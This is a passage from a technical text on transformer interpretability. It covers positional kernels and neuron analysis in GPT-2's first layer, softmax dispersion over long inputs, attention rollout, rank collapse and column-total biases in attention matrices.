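This is the pattern the head would show if every token in the text were identical, because the content factor would then be the same in every column and cancel. Writing g_i(t) for the content factor exp(v_i(t)), the full attention weight is

A_ij = pos_ij · g_i(t_j) / Σ_k pos_ik · g_i(t_k)

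Moving a constant from the positional part of a score to the content part changes neither the kernel nor the weight. For a fixed query, the kernel is therefore well defined, but the content factor is defined only up to a constant multiple.

The 12 heads of the first layer, numbered from 0 to 11, have three kinds of kernel.

| Kernel | How the weight falls off | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Within about five tokens | 3, 4, 7 |
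| Slowly decaying | Over about 50 tokens | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 |
| Close to uniform | Hardly at all | 5, 11 |

The kernels depend mostly on the distance between query and key, and only weakly on the query token. A local kernel therefore looks like a narrow strip along the main diagonal, and a slowly decaying one like a wide strip that fades towards the left. Local heads are well suited to recognising words that span several tokens, such as "alpaca", which GPT-2 splits into two tokens.

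A head with a uniform kernel can still have uneven attention. Head 5 gives almost all its weight to earlier copies of the current token, wherever they are in the text. Its kernel is nearly flat, so the selection comes from its content factor. Head 1 also attends to copies, but its kernel gives more weight to nearby ones. A reader who sees sharp peaks in head 5's attention matrix could easily miss that position has almost no effect on them.

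### Why broad heads have stable denominators

The kernel and the content factors come straight from the model's weights. An attention weight also needs the denominator

Z_i = Σ_k pos_ik · g_i(t_k)

which involves every token up to position i. Since the kernel sums to one, Z_i is a weighted average of the content factors in the row. Nobody can list its possible values in advance. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so two free positions alone allow about 2.5 billion combinations.

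How much this matters depends on how many tokens share the row. Suppose a head has an even kernel over four tokens, one with a content factor of 2 and three with a factor of 1. Then Z is 1.25 and the first token has a weight of 0.4. Replacing one of the other tokens with a word whose factor is 6 raises Z to 2.5 and halves the first token's weight to 0.2. With an even kernel over 50 tokens, the same change raises Z only from 1.02 to 1.12, and the first token loses 9 per cent of its weight.

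To generalise this, Gibson fixes the query's position and token and treats the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution, such as the words of a particular kind of text. Each term of Z_i is then a constant, pos_ik, times a random content factor. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent terms add up:

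Var(Z_i) = Var(g) · Σ_{k<i} pos_ik²

The sum stops before k = i because the query token itself is fixed.

If the kernel is even over m tokens, its squares sum to m · (1/m)² = 1/m, so the standard deviation of Z is that of a single content factor divided by √m. This is about a sevenfold reduction for 50 tokens but only 2.2-fold for five. Decaying kernels give similar results. For example, the squares of a kernel that falls by about 4 per cent with each step back sum to 0.02, the same as for an even spread over 50 tokens.

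The reciprocal of the sum of squares is therefore an effective number of tokens, like the one based on entropy, but a single heavy token lowers it much more. For the earlier row of 1,000 positions with half its weight on the first token, it is 4, compared with 63 for the entropy-based number. Anyone who uses this measure on heads with an attention sink should leave out the first few positions.

A head needs both a broad kernel and a weak preference for particular tokens to keep Z stable, because the variance of the content factor matters as much as the width of the kernel. For example, a head that attends strongly to copies of the current token might have a content factor of 100 for a copy and 1 for anything else. With an even kernel over 50 tokens, Z is 1 if none of them is a copy and 2.98 if one is.

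Gibson also gives bounds on how often Z can stray from its mean. If every content factor lies between A and B, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an error of t or more to

2 · exp(−2t² / ((B − A)² · Σ_{k<i} pos_ik²))

The paper omits the leading 2 that the two-sided inequality needs. If the factors lie between 0.5 and 2 and the kernel is spread over 50 tokens, the probability that Z differs from its mean by 0.25 or more is at most 12 per cent. For a kernel spread over five tokens, the bound is above 1, so it places no limit on the probability.

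Words in real texts aren't independent. A list of names or a block of code puts many similar tokens next to each other, and their content factors are correlated. If the factors came in runs of five equal values, 50 tokens would be equivalent to ten independent ones, and the reduction would be about threefold instead of sevenfold.

Boursier and Boyer (2025) later made the same assumption in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*. They proved that, with independent tokens, the output of a single softmax layer approaches a fixed limit as the text gets longer. The hard part of the proof is the rare case in which one exponentiated score is very large. They handle it by using the fact that the output can't leave the region enclosed by the value vectors, which limits how far one dominant token can move the output.

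Boursier and Boyer also show that when the tokens follow a Gaussian distribution, the limit is a linear function of the query, up to a constant. Gibson's approximation fixes the query instead and is linear in the tokens of the context. In both results, averaging over enough tokens simplifies row normalisation. However, Boursier and Boyer's theorem does not account for position, and its rate of convergence depends on the model's weights, so it gives no guarantee for 50 tokens of English.

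### Denominators in real texts

The variance formula explains why Z should be steady within one kind of text, but not why it should be similar in a novel and a news report, since the mean of the content factor could differ between them. Gibson therefore measured both, always with the token "the" in the query position.

Relative to their average over 1,000 texts, the denominators of the six heads were moderately stable from position to position within a text, but their level could differ between texts. This was clearest in head 2 on a Java program.

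To compare texts, Gibson computed each head's denominator at position 512, halfway through GPT-2's maximum length, in 1,000 web texts. Each head's values clustered around a central value, more tightly for some heads than for others. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most. Their content factors depend on whether a token is a stop word (a very common word such as "the" or "of"), and texts differ in how many stop words they contain. Programs have an unusual share of stop words and produced outliers in heads 6 and 8.

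In ordinary prose, treating the denominator as a constant should cause an error of at most about 25 per cent in the worst heads, 6 and 8, and much less in the others. If the content factors were unrelated to topic, their averages would be similar in most texts, so the model need not have learned to produce the clustering.

The start of a text is an exception. GPT-2 begins each text with an end-of-text token, which has a large content factor in these heads. For roughly the first 50 positions, this token is within the kernel's range and receives a large share of the attention weight, leaving less for the words. At later positions, the kernel reduces the token's weight to almost nothing.

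A steady Z also allows some comparisons between weights in different rows, despite the earlier warning. In these heads, dividing a weight by the kernel's value at that position gives g_i(t_j)/Z_i. If Z barely changes, this ratio measures how strongly the head favours the token and can be compared between rows with the same query token.

### From six heads to a weighted bag of tokens

The stable heads are 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. They write to the residual stream, and the first layer's feed-forward network then reads it. Each neuron in that network takes the dot product of its input weights w with the normalised residual vector and activates if the result is high enough. Gibson approximates what the six heads add to this number as follows:

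1. Write every attention weight as kernel times content factor, divided by Z.
2. Replace each head's Z with its value in a single "calibration text" that has an average share of stop words.
3. Replace the six kernels, which are much alike, with their median.
4. Ignore the small effect of the key's position on what each head writes, and treat the second normalisation as division by a constant L.

The contribution to a neuron is then

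Σ_j pos_j · c(t_j), where c(t) = Σ_h g_h(t) · (f_h(t) · w) / (Z_h · L)

The inner sum runs over the six heads, and f_h(t) is the vector that head h would write if it gave all its attention to token t. For each neuron, c(t) is a table with one number per token in the vocabulary. Word order now matters only through the kernel, so the heads together supply a bag of tokens in which recent ones count for more. Only the six denominators come from a text.

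The neuron adds up evidence from each token separately, much as a naive Bayes topic classifier does for a document. No single token can contribute much. If the kernel falls by 4 per cent per step, its largest value is about 0.04, so a token with c(t) = 5 adds at most 0.2. The neuron therefore activates only if there are many such tokens or its threshold is low.

### Neurons that respond to the kind of text

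Gibson used these tables to look for neurons that are sensitive to the surrounding text, selecting those whose twentieth-largest value of |c(t)| exceeded 5. A little over 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons met this criterion, and most of them had high-scoring tokens from a recognisable subject, such as astronomy, motor racing, legal drafting or role-playing games.

Neuron 704 separates Commonwealth from American English. Its highest contributions include "favour", "centre", "behaviour", "London" and "BBC", and its lowest include "favor", "center", "behavior", "Texas" and "baseball". It did not activate on the calibration text, so the procedure can find a neuron without an example of what the neuron detects.

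Researchers usually interpret a neuron by looking at the texts in a large collection that activate it most. For neuron 704, these are mostly price lists full of pound signs, because "£" is strong evidence of British text and a price list repeats it many times. An automatic labelling method that used such examples described the neuron in terms of countries, regions and sums of money. The table of contributions avoids this mistake because it also shows the spellings, including those that lower the neuron's activation.

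The table describes only the neuron's input. Neuron 300 responds to nearly the same British words as neuron 704, but their outputs point in opposite directions, so the two may partly cancel. It is still unclear what GPT-2 does with the distinction.

The published list also makes the neurons look more coherent than they are. Gibson had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, name each neuron from its top 50 tokens and told it to reject neurons whose tokens were mostly fragments or looked offensive. For some neurons above the threshold, the top contributions were "glitch tokens", odd strings that rarely occur in normal text. The paper gives no count of the rejected neurons, so readers can tell from the list that many neurons have a clear subject, but not what share do.

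### How close the predictions are

Gibson compared the approximation with the six heads' true contribution to each selected neuron on 1,000 random web texts. The median correlation was 0.9485, and the median fraction of variance unexplained (the squared error of the predictions divided by the variance of the true values) was 0.1426.

A correlation of 0.9485 would leave 10 per cent of the variance unexplained if the predictions had the right average and scale. The figure of 14 per cent suggests that the predictions are also slightly off in average or scale, although the two medians may come from different neurons. Gibson saw a small systematic bias in some neurons and had no explanation for it.

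A wrong denominator can cause such an error. If a text's true Z is 20 per cent below the calibration value, the approximation understates that head's contribution by a fifth at every position. The predicted curve then has the right shape but the wrong height, which barely affects the correlation. Something similar happened with neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts. The approximation consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible, which has an unusual share of stop words.

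Predictions for single positions are rougher. A test on neuron 1710 predicted its whole input, with crude estimates added for the other heads. The predictions rose and fell with the true values and mostly agreed on whether the neuron would activate, but individual predictions had noise of about ±0.5. By the arithmetic above, that is more than two strong tokens could contribute. The method is therefore accurate enough to identify what a neuron responds to, but not to replace the model's own calculation.

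None of these comparisons goes beyond the first layer, so the correlations don't show whether later layers average the noise away or depend on exact values. A stricter test would be to replace the six heads in GPT-2 with the approximation and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

### Where the method stops working

All the published tables are for the query token "the". Gibson also put "the" in the query position when computing the true contributions, so the reported accuracy applies only to that token. The kernels change little with the query token, but the content factors can change more, particularly in heads 0 and 2. A different query token would need its own denominators and tables.

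The calibration text has to resemble the text under study, so Gibson suggests calibrating on a program when studying programs. One could also sort texts into groups with similar denominators and use a separate calibration set for each group. Either change would probably improve the predictions, but would also make the method rely more on data and less on the weights.

Deeper layers are harder to analyse. The exact table c(t) exists because a first-layer key depends on one token and one position. By the second layer, each vector contains information from many tokens, so the same word can have a different key every time it occurs. Averaging the keys at each position over many texts still gives an estimate of a kernel, as a later section describes, but this assumes that the average content is the same at every position. Attention to the end-of-text token, which many later heads use as a sink,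 breaks that assumption.

GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and few current models add position vectors to their token embeddings as it does. The T5 and ALiBi schemes would be easier to handle. They add a number to each attention score that depends only on distance, so a softmax over those numbers gives the kernel directly, and layer normalisation doesn't complicate this.

Most recent models use rotary encoding instead, in which position and content don't enter the score as separate terms. Gibson points out that such a head could favour one token over another at even positions and do the reverse at odd ones. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) shows that the entanglement arises because the content of the query and key shifts the distance at which their match is strongest. Because of the same difficulty, *LLM Biases* (2026) has to restrict the model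 to isolate a positional factor.

Some rotary heads may still have something close to a positional kernel. *TriAttention* (2026) considers heads whose queries and keys, before rotation, cluster tightly around fixed centres. Replacing each query and key with its centre makes the score a function of distance alone, and softmax turns that function into something much like a positional kernel. This approximation captures the part of the pattern common to all texts but omits the differences between tokens that the GPT-2 neurons depend on.

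*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) splits a rotary score into the value it would have at distance zero and a remainder that depends on distance, then divides the size of the remainder by the size of the distance-zero value. This ratio is zero exactly when distance has no effect over the range tested. But it also includes terms that are constant along a row. Softmax cancels those terms, so two heads with identical attention patterns can have different ratios.

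One can also classify a head by its behaviour, without splitting the score. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) defines positional and symbolic behaviour and proves that they are mutually exclusive. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) informally describes a positional head as one that keeps the same pattern when the input tokens are shuffled, and a symbolic head as one whose weights move with the tokens. In GPT-2, a head with a constant content factor is positional and a head with a flat kernel is symbolic. A perfectly even row would fit both informal descriptions, since shuffling equal weights changes nothing.

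## How attention flattens over long inputs and stacked layers

The broad heads in GPT-2 small spread their attention because of what they learned, but attention can also flatten for other reasons. In a long text, each row divides the same total of 1 among more positions. In a deep model, each layer averages vectors that earlier layers have already averaged.

### One strong match in a long row

Suppose a row has n positions. One key has a score Δ higher than the rest, and the other n − 1 keys all have the same score. As in the earlier example of a vertical band that fades down the matrix, we can set the common score to 0, and the strong key's weight is

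A = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1)

| Score gap Δ | n = 1,000 | n = 16,000 | n = 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With a gap Δ of 10, the key gets nearly all the weight in its row at 1,000 tokens but only 15 per cent at 128,000, although the query matches it just as well. The key gets half the weight when Δ = log(n − 1), which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000. Each time the text doubles in length, the gap must therefore grow by about 0.69 to keep the weight the same.

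### Softmax dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this flattening, which they call dispersion, happens in any transformer whose heads attend to the whole text, if the text is long enough. As shown earlier, if the scores in a row of n positions lie within δ of each other, no weight in that row can exceed exp(δ)/n. So if δ stays below a fixed limit, every weight must shrink towards zero as n grows.

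The main step is to show that δ is bounded. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a bounded region. Softmax averages and continuous feed-forward layers keep the vectors in a bounded region. Queries, keys and their dot products therefore stay bounded however long the text is.

The theorem doesn't give a length at which dispersion becomes a problem, so Veličković and colleagues measured the spread δ in two Gemma models on a program of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across the heads of Gemma 2B and 5.82 across those of Gemma 7B, with maxima of 14.78 and 32.74. In a row of 4,000 positions with a spread of 5.69, no token can have more than about 7 per cent of the weight. With a spread of 14.78, one token could have 72 per cent of the weight in a row of a million positions. Dispersion therefore limits some heads at ordinary lengths and others only at much greater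 lengths.

They also trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in a set and report one of its features. The sets used in training had at most 16 items. As the sets grew, the head's weights spread out and accuracy fell.

| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

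In the last column, the scores are divided by a temperature before the softmax, and a lower temperature gives a sharper row. Veličković and colleagues chose the temperature from the row's entropy, without retraining the model. Setting it to zero would put all the weight on the highest score, but on large sets that score sometimes belongs to the wrong item. The gains were statistically significant but small, and Veličković and colleagues describe the method as an ad hoc fix to which the theorem still applies. The method helped Gemma 2B on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks when they also applied it during fine-tuning.

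The theorem limits the weight on any single token, but not the total weight on a group. If one token in every hundred scores 10 higher than the rest, those tokens together hold 99.5 per cent of the weight at any input length n, although each one's weight falls as 1/n. A head that attends to many similar tokens can therefore keep working in long texts, but a head that depends on one particular token eventually fails as the text gets longer.

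### How many tokens a head can separate

In *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025), Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues proved the 1/n decline for a wider family of rules. Each rule applies a smooth positive function that doesn't depend on the number of tokens to every score, then divides the results by their sum across the row. If the scores are bounded, every weight lies between C₁/n and C₂/n, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The family includes normalised sigmoid attention but not plain sigmoid attention, which doesn't divide by the row's sum.

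They then asked how well the N most-attended tokens stand apart from the others. Write x_i for a token's embedding and α_i for its weight. Adding up α_i x_i over the N selected tokens gives a vector s, and the measure of separation is the total distance from s to all the other weighted vectors:

D = Σ ‖α_i x_i − s‖, summed over the n − N tokens not selected

Mudarisov and colleagues derived an upper bound on D and an approximation to its average when the N tokens are chosen at random. They tested both on all 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2, using chapters of *War and Peace*. With N fixed at 5, D grew roughly in proportion to the text length, from 32 to 1,024 tokens. With the text length fixed at 1,024 tokens, D levelled off once N passed 20. Once N reached about 6 per cent of the text, or around 60 of 1,024 tokens, they could no longer detect a statistically significant difference between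 the real and random-choice distances. They concluded that softmax attention discriminates well only among a small fraction of the text.

D is a questionable measure of this, though. The unselected tokens usually have tiny weights, so each term is close to the length of s, and D is roughly n − N times that length. It grows with the text and vanishes as N approaches n because the number of terms changes. At N = n/2 the bound generally keeps growing with n, so it doesn't prove the paper's claim that the distance must collapse once N grows in proportion to n. The 6 per cent figure also rests on a test that failed to find a difference, which doesn't show that none exists.

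Under a second measure, a selected token is distinguishable if its weighted vector is at least as close to s as the nearest unselected one. In GPT-2, the distinguishable share fell until N was about 16, then stayed between 70 and 85 per cent. The paper presents about 80 per cent as a geometric limit, but the bound in its theorem varies with the weights and the chosen radius. The figure therefore describes GPT-2 rather than softmax in general, and it applies to weighted token embeddings, not the value vectors that a head averages.

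Their third result is that sharper attention makes training less stable, because at temperature T a small change in the scores can change the weights by an amount proportional to 1/T. Mudarisov and colleagues give a limit of 1/(4T) on this sensitivity. The correct maximum is 1/(2T), which a row with two equally scored tokens reaches, but the dependence on T is the same. In GPT-2, the measured sensitivity followed the 1/T trend below T = 0.1.

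### Scaling the scores with length

A common remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor β_n that grows with the text. If β_n = c log n, the strong key's exponential becomes n^(cΔ) and its weight is

A = n^(cΔ) / (n^(cΔ) + n − 1)

As n grows, the weight tends to 1 if the gap Δ is greater than 1/c and to 0 if it is less, so the model can keep a row sharp at any length if the gap is above that threshold. If we choose c so that nothing changes at 1,000 tokens, then at 128,000 tokens a key with a gap of 10 has a weight of 0.995 instead of 0.15, and a key with a gap of 5 has a weight of 0.037 instead of 0.001.

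In *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that log n is the critical scaling rate in a simplified model. All the tokens' vectors collapse to a single direction if the scaling is much weaker, and each token attends only to itself if it is much stronger. They say this justifies the scaling used in the Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a model to longer texts. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) likewise reports that, at this rate, attention concentrates on a limited number of tokens, and which tokens those are still depends on the content.

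Other analyses recommend different rates, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about the scores. They show that the right rate depends on how many tokens score within any given distance of the top one. No single rule therefore suits every head. In the example above, all the competitors have the same score, so log n is right. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest would rise as the text got longer, and the square root of log n would be enough.

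### Attention rollout

In deep layers, as the BERT studies showed, a position's vector also contains information from many other tokens. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced, tries to trace the weights back to the input. If position i gives position k a weight of 0.5 in layer 2, and position k gave token j a weight of 0.4 in layer 1, then this route contributes 0.2. Adding up the routes through every k amounts to multiplying the two matrices:

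R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ · · · A⁽²⁾ A⁽¹⁾

To allow for the residual connection, Abnar and Zuidema first replaced each matrix A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix. They also averaged the heads in each layer.

They tested the method on a six-layer model without a causal mask, trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They measured each token's importance by replacing it with an "unknown" token and recording how much the prediction changed. The table gives the rank correlation with that measure. Attention flow, their alternative method, treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the largest possible flow back to each token.

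| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout is much better than the raw weights in the upper layers, but its best result is hardly better than that of the raw weights in layer 1. In a version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, all three correlated only weakly with the gradients in the last layer, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

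Rollout also creates patterns of its own. The product of two matrices whose rows sum to one also has rows that sum to one, so it looks like an ordinary attention matrix. Each entry in column j of the product AB is a weighted average of the entries in column j of B. The column's largest entry therefore can't rise and its smallest can't fall, and with more layers the entries usually move closer together. As the rows become alike, vertical bands appear, even if no single layer contains any.

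### Why causal averaging drifts to the first token

With a causal mask, the rows usually converge on the first token. The simplest case is a head that attends evenly to everything it can see. For three tokens, its matrix is

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives a last row of 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. The first figure is the average of column 1, (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so a route that reaches it stays there, while routes through other positions can still move to earlier ones. The next table shows the last row after more layers, with and without the equal share that rollout assumes for the residual connection.

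| Layers | Attention only | Half attention, half residual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.319, 0.236, 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.787, 0.176, 0.037 | 0.452, 0.251, 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.000 | 0.905, 0.078, 0.017 |

Rollout over ten layers of a causal model gives the first token nearly all the weight, even though no single layer gives it extra weight. Abnar and Zuidema anticipated this bias and advised correcting for the number of positions each row can attend to before applying rollout.

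Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the result for long texts. If x is a token's position as a fraction of the text, H layers of even causal attention give it an influence on the last position of

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every position has equal influence. The first tenth of the text accounts for 33 per cent of the total influence after two layers, 80 per cent after four and 97 per cent after six. A residual connection adds a spike at the last token, because that token's vector can pass straight up through the layers. Influence then forms a U shape, with little in the middle, as in the two-layer example with a residual connection.

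Chowdhury compared the theory with an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model by measuring how strongly each of 2,048 input positions affected the final vector. The measurements had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory, and removing the rotary position encoding barely changed the curve. A trained Qwen2 kept the broad U shape but had additional spikes where one document ended and the next began.

The evidence is not enough to support the paper's claim that this is the true origin of attention sinks. Sinks appear within a single layer's attention matrix, whereas attention in each of the untrained model's layers is nearly uniform. The calculation also doesn't explain why an extra key with a value of zero took over the sink in Gu and colleagues' models.

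The first token doesn't have all the influence in real models, although *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that attention-only causal models approach this as depth increases. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to residual connections whose strength varies between layers. Each layer becomes (1 − λ_t)I + λ_t A⁽ᵗ⁾, where λ_t is the share of attention. Under the paper's assumptions, influence collapses onto the first token if the sum of λ_t grows without limit as layers are added, but not if the sum stays finite. Any fixed share, such as one half, therefore still leads to collapse.

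A model with a finite number of layers never reaches that limit, so the shares matter more in practice. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated them from the model's own vectors and compared the resulting profiles with measured token influence in 30 model and dataset combinations. The average discrepancy was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for attention alone. A fixed share of one half did about as badly as ignoring the residual connection. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' finding that other positions contribute far less than half of a token's new vector in BERT. For models with rotary encoding, the new profiles also account for the value and output matrices, so they aren't products of raw attention matrices.

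### Rank collapse

Rollout describes weights, but repeated averaging also makes the tokens' vectors alike. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proved this for networks made only of attention layers, without residual connections or feed-forward networks. Researchers call the effect rank collapse because a matrix of identical vectors has rank one.

Let r measure how far the token vectors are from being identical. For one layer with a single head, the theorem says that

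r_new ≤ C · r³

where C depends on the sizes of the weight matrices. If C is 1 and r starts at 0.1, it is at most 0.001 after one layer and 0.000000001 after two. The cube comes from the way softmax handles similar tokens:

1. Write each token's vector as a common vector plus a small difference of size r.
2. In the scores, the parts that are constant along a row cancel. Parts that depend only on the key give every row the same pattern.
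3. Rows can differ only through the product of the query's difference and the key's difference, which has size r².
4. These row differences act on value vectors that themselves differ by r, so the outputs differ by about r³.

So similar tokens produce similar rows, which make the tokens even more similar. The bound guarantees this collapse only when C and r are small enough, but Dong and colleagues saw it more widely in their experiments.

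A residual connection can stop the collapse because it lets the original vectors bypass every attention layer. Dong and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist, not that every model with residual connections avoids collapse. Feed-forward networks can slow the collapse by magnifying differences between tokens. When the researchers removed the residual connections from BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, the vectors rapidly became alike. The feed-forward networks didn't seem to help, but their inputs were very different from those in training. As noted earlier, attention sinks can also slow the mixing.

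Dong and colleagues' theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that collapse also occurs with a causal mask or a sliding window, as long as all positions can draw on some common token, directly or through several layers. The paper's bound allows slower collapse when attention is local or concentrated, because information then takes longer to spread.

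The two papers disagree about layer normalisation. Dong and colleagues argued that it plays no role, because rescaling the coordinates of the vectors can't raise the rank of the matrix. Wu and colleagues modelled it as dividing each token's vector by its length, and found that it can prevent collapse, depending on the value matrices. With some value matrices, the tokens still collapse to a common point. With others, they can settle into arrangements of any rank, and in one example two tokens stay apart indefinitely.

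### A recency bias in the next layer's scores

Layer normalisation can also favour recent tokens. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies stacked causal attention layers with no position encoding, feed-forward networks or learned parameters. The tokens are independent random vectors with d coordinates. Each layer normalises the vectors and uses them directly as queries, keys and values.

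In the first layer, a token's score with itself is √d and its score with any other token is close to 0. With E = exp(√d), position j therefore gives its own vector a weight of E/(E + j − 1) and each earlier vector 1/(E + j − 1).

Now take a query at position i in the second layer and a key at an earlier position j. Both contain information from tokens 1 to j, so a later key has more tokens in common with the query. But row normalisation also gives each of those tokens a smaller weight in the key. Without layer normalisation, the two effects cancel exactly and the score doesn't depend on j. Averages over more tokens are shorter vectors, however, and layer normalisation scales them back up. The score becomes

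s_ij ≈ √d · (E + j − 1) / (√(E² + i − 1) · √(E² + j − 1))

which rises with j, so the query prefers more recent keys.

With independent tokens, the effect is tiny. For d = 16 and a query at position 10, the formula gives the key at position 9 only about 1 per cent more weight than the key at position 1. In simulations with ten tokens, Kim and colleagues measured how often the nearer of two earlier keys had the higher score, excluding each token's score with itself. For d = 64, the rate was 0.5000, equal to chance. When the token vectors shared a common component, as they do in trained models, the rate rose to 0.5544, or 0.5457 with a residual connection. For d = 16, the corresponding rates were 0.6382 and 0.5931.

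This is compatible with the drift to the first token, because Kim and colleagues describe scores within one layer, while the drift concerns influence accumulated over many layers. A model can give recent keys slightly higher scores in every layer and still pass on more information from the start of the text, because that information has more routes to the end. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that encodings which favour recent keys shift the accumulated influence towards recent tokens, but this offsets only part of the drift. The theorem of Kim and colleagues covers only the second layer, and they didn't study how the bias interacts with rotary encoding.

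### Finding the cause of a flat band

The rows of a causal attention matrix vary in length, which helps to identify dispersion. If one matching token scores 5 higher than every other token, a head gives it a weight of 0.89 in row 20 but 0.13 in row 1,000, so the matrix is sharp at the top and flat at the bottom. A head that has learned to attend evenly is flat in the short rows too. Heads with a limited reach, such as those in GPT-2's first layer, spread their weight over about 50 tokens regardless of the text's length.

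A more direct test is to add filler to the text and track the attention weights on two keys that were already there. If both weights fall but their ratio stays the same, the larger denominator caused the drop. This test works best in the first layer, because in later layers the filler can also change the queries and keys.

If a vertical band appears in a rollout but not in the separate layers, the multiplication produced it. A useful baseline is the product of evenly spread causal matrices with the same number of layers and the same residual shares. Only the difference from that baseline is evidence of what the heads learned. An untrained copy of the model can also serve as the baseline.

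Attention in a single deep layer can also be flat because the residual vectors entering it have become similar across positions. If those vectors are nearly identical, a head has little basis for weighting one position above another. If they differ clearly but the head's keys don't, its key matrix is discarding the differences, which suggests the flatness comes from something the head learned.

Attention in Abnar and Zuidema's model looked almost uniform above the third layer, and they suggested that the vectors there had come to carry similar information. The inputs were single sentences, so length is an unlikely cause. But the published maps average eight heads, and averaging can hide sharply focused ones. Plotting each head separately and measuring how similar the vectors were would help distinguish the two explanations.

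## Column totals and column normalisation

Each row of a softmax attention matrix sums to 1, but a column can total anything from 0 to the number of rows that can attend to its token. A column total is all the attention that one token receives, so it can seem to measure the token's importance. Computing it takes only one pass through the model and gives a single number per token. Most methods that shrink a language model's cache by discarding tokens rank them by the attention they have received, according to *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026).

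### The bias from the causal mask

Under a causal mask, column totals favour early tokens, whatever the tokens are. If every row spreads its attention evenly, row i gives each permitted position a weight of 1/i. Column j then has the total

C_j = 1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n

For a text of 8 tokens, this gives:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column total | 2.72 | 1.72 | 1.22 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.125 |
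| Average over rows that can attend to the token | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.125 |

The first token's total is about 22 times the last token's, although the head splits each row's weight evenly among the available tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the two totals are 7.49 and 0.001. Early tokens appear in more rows, and the extra rows are the short ones at the top of the matrix, where an even share is large. Row 1 has only one entry, so it adds 1 to the first column. The last token appears only in the last row, so its total cannot exceed 1.

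Averaging each column over the rows that can attend to the token corrects for the number of rows but not for their different lengths, so a bias remains. Ogasa and Arase first multiply every weight in row i by i, so that evenly spread attention gives every column the same average. Another option is to divide each column total by C_j.

Both corrections assume that even attention is the right baseline. In a head where every token attends only to itself, the column totals are all 1, so there is no bias to remove. Dividing them by C_j gives 0.37 for the first of eight tokens and 8 for the last, which creates a strong bias towards late tokens. Real models contain both broad and local heads, so it is safer to estimate the effect of position from the data.

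### Column averages in 67 models

Maiorca and colleagues took this approach. They averaged value-weighted attention, introduced in the section on BERT, down each column. For column j, this gives

m_j = ‖f(x_j)‖ · (1/n) Σ_i A_ij

A token's column total has been called its marginal attention. Summing this over all the heads in a model and dividing by the total for all tokens gives the token's share of the model's attention.

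The study covers 67 open models with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters and 850 documents from 17 kinds of text. Models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers gave every character the value of its token. They then converted the values to ranks, divided each document into 50 stretches by position and subtracted each stretch's average rank.

This removes a trend with position, whatever its shape, but it also removes real differences between parts of a document. If the opening paragraph matters more than the rest, the adjusted values can't show it. Converting to ranks also limits the effect of an attention sink, because a token that receives most of the attention ranks only one place above the next token.

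| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| One model and the average of the other 66 | 0.87 |
| The same, without value weights | 0.86 |
| One model and the average of the others on a different document | 0.02 |
| Two models | 0.76 |
| A base model and its instruction-tuned version | 0.97 |

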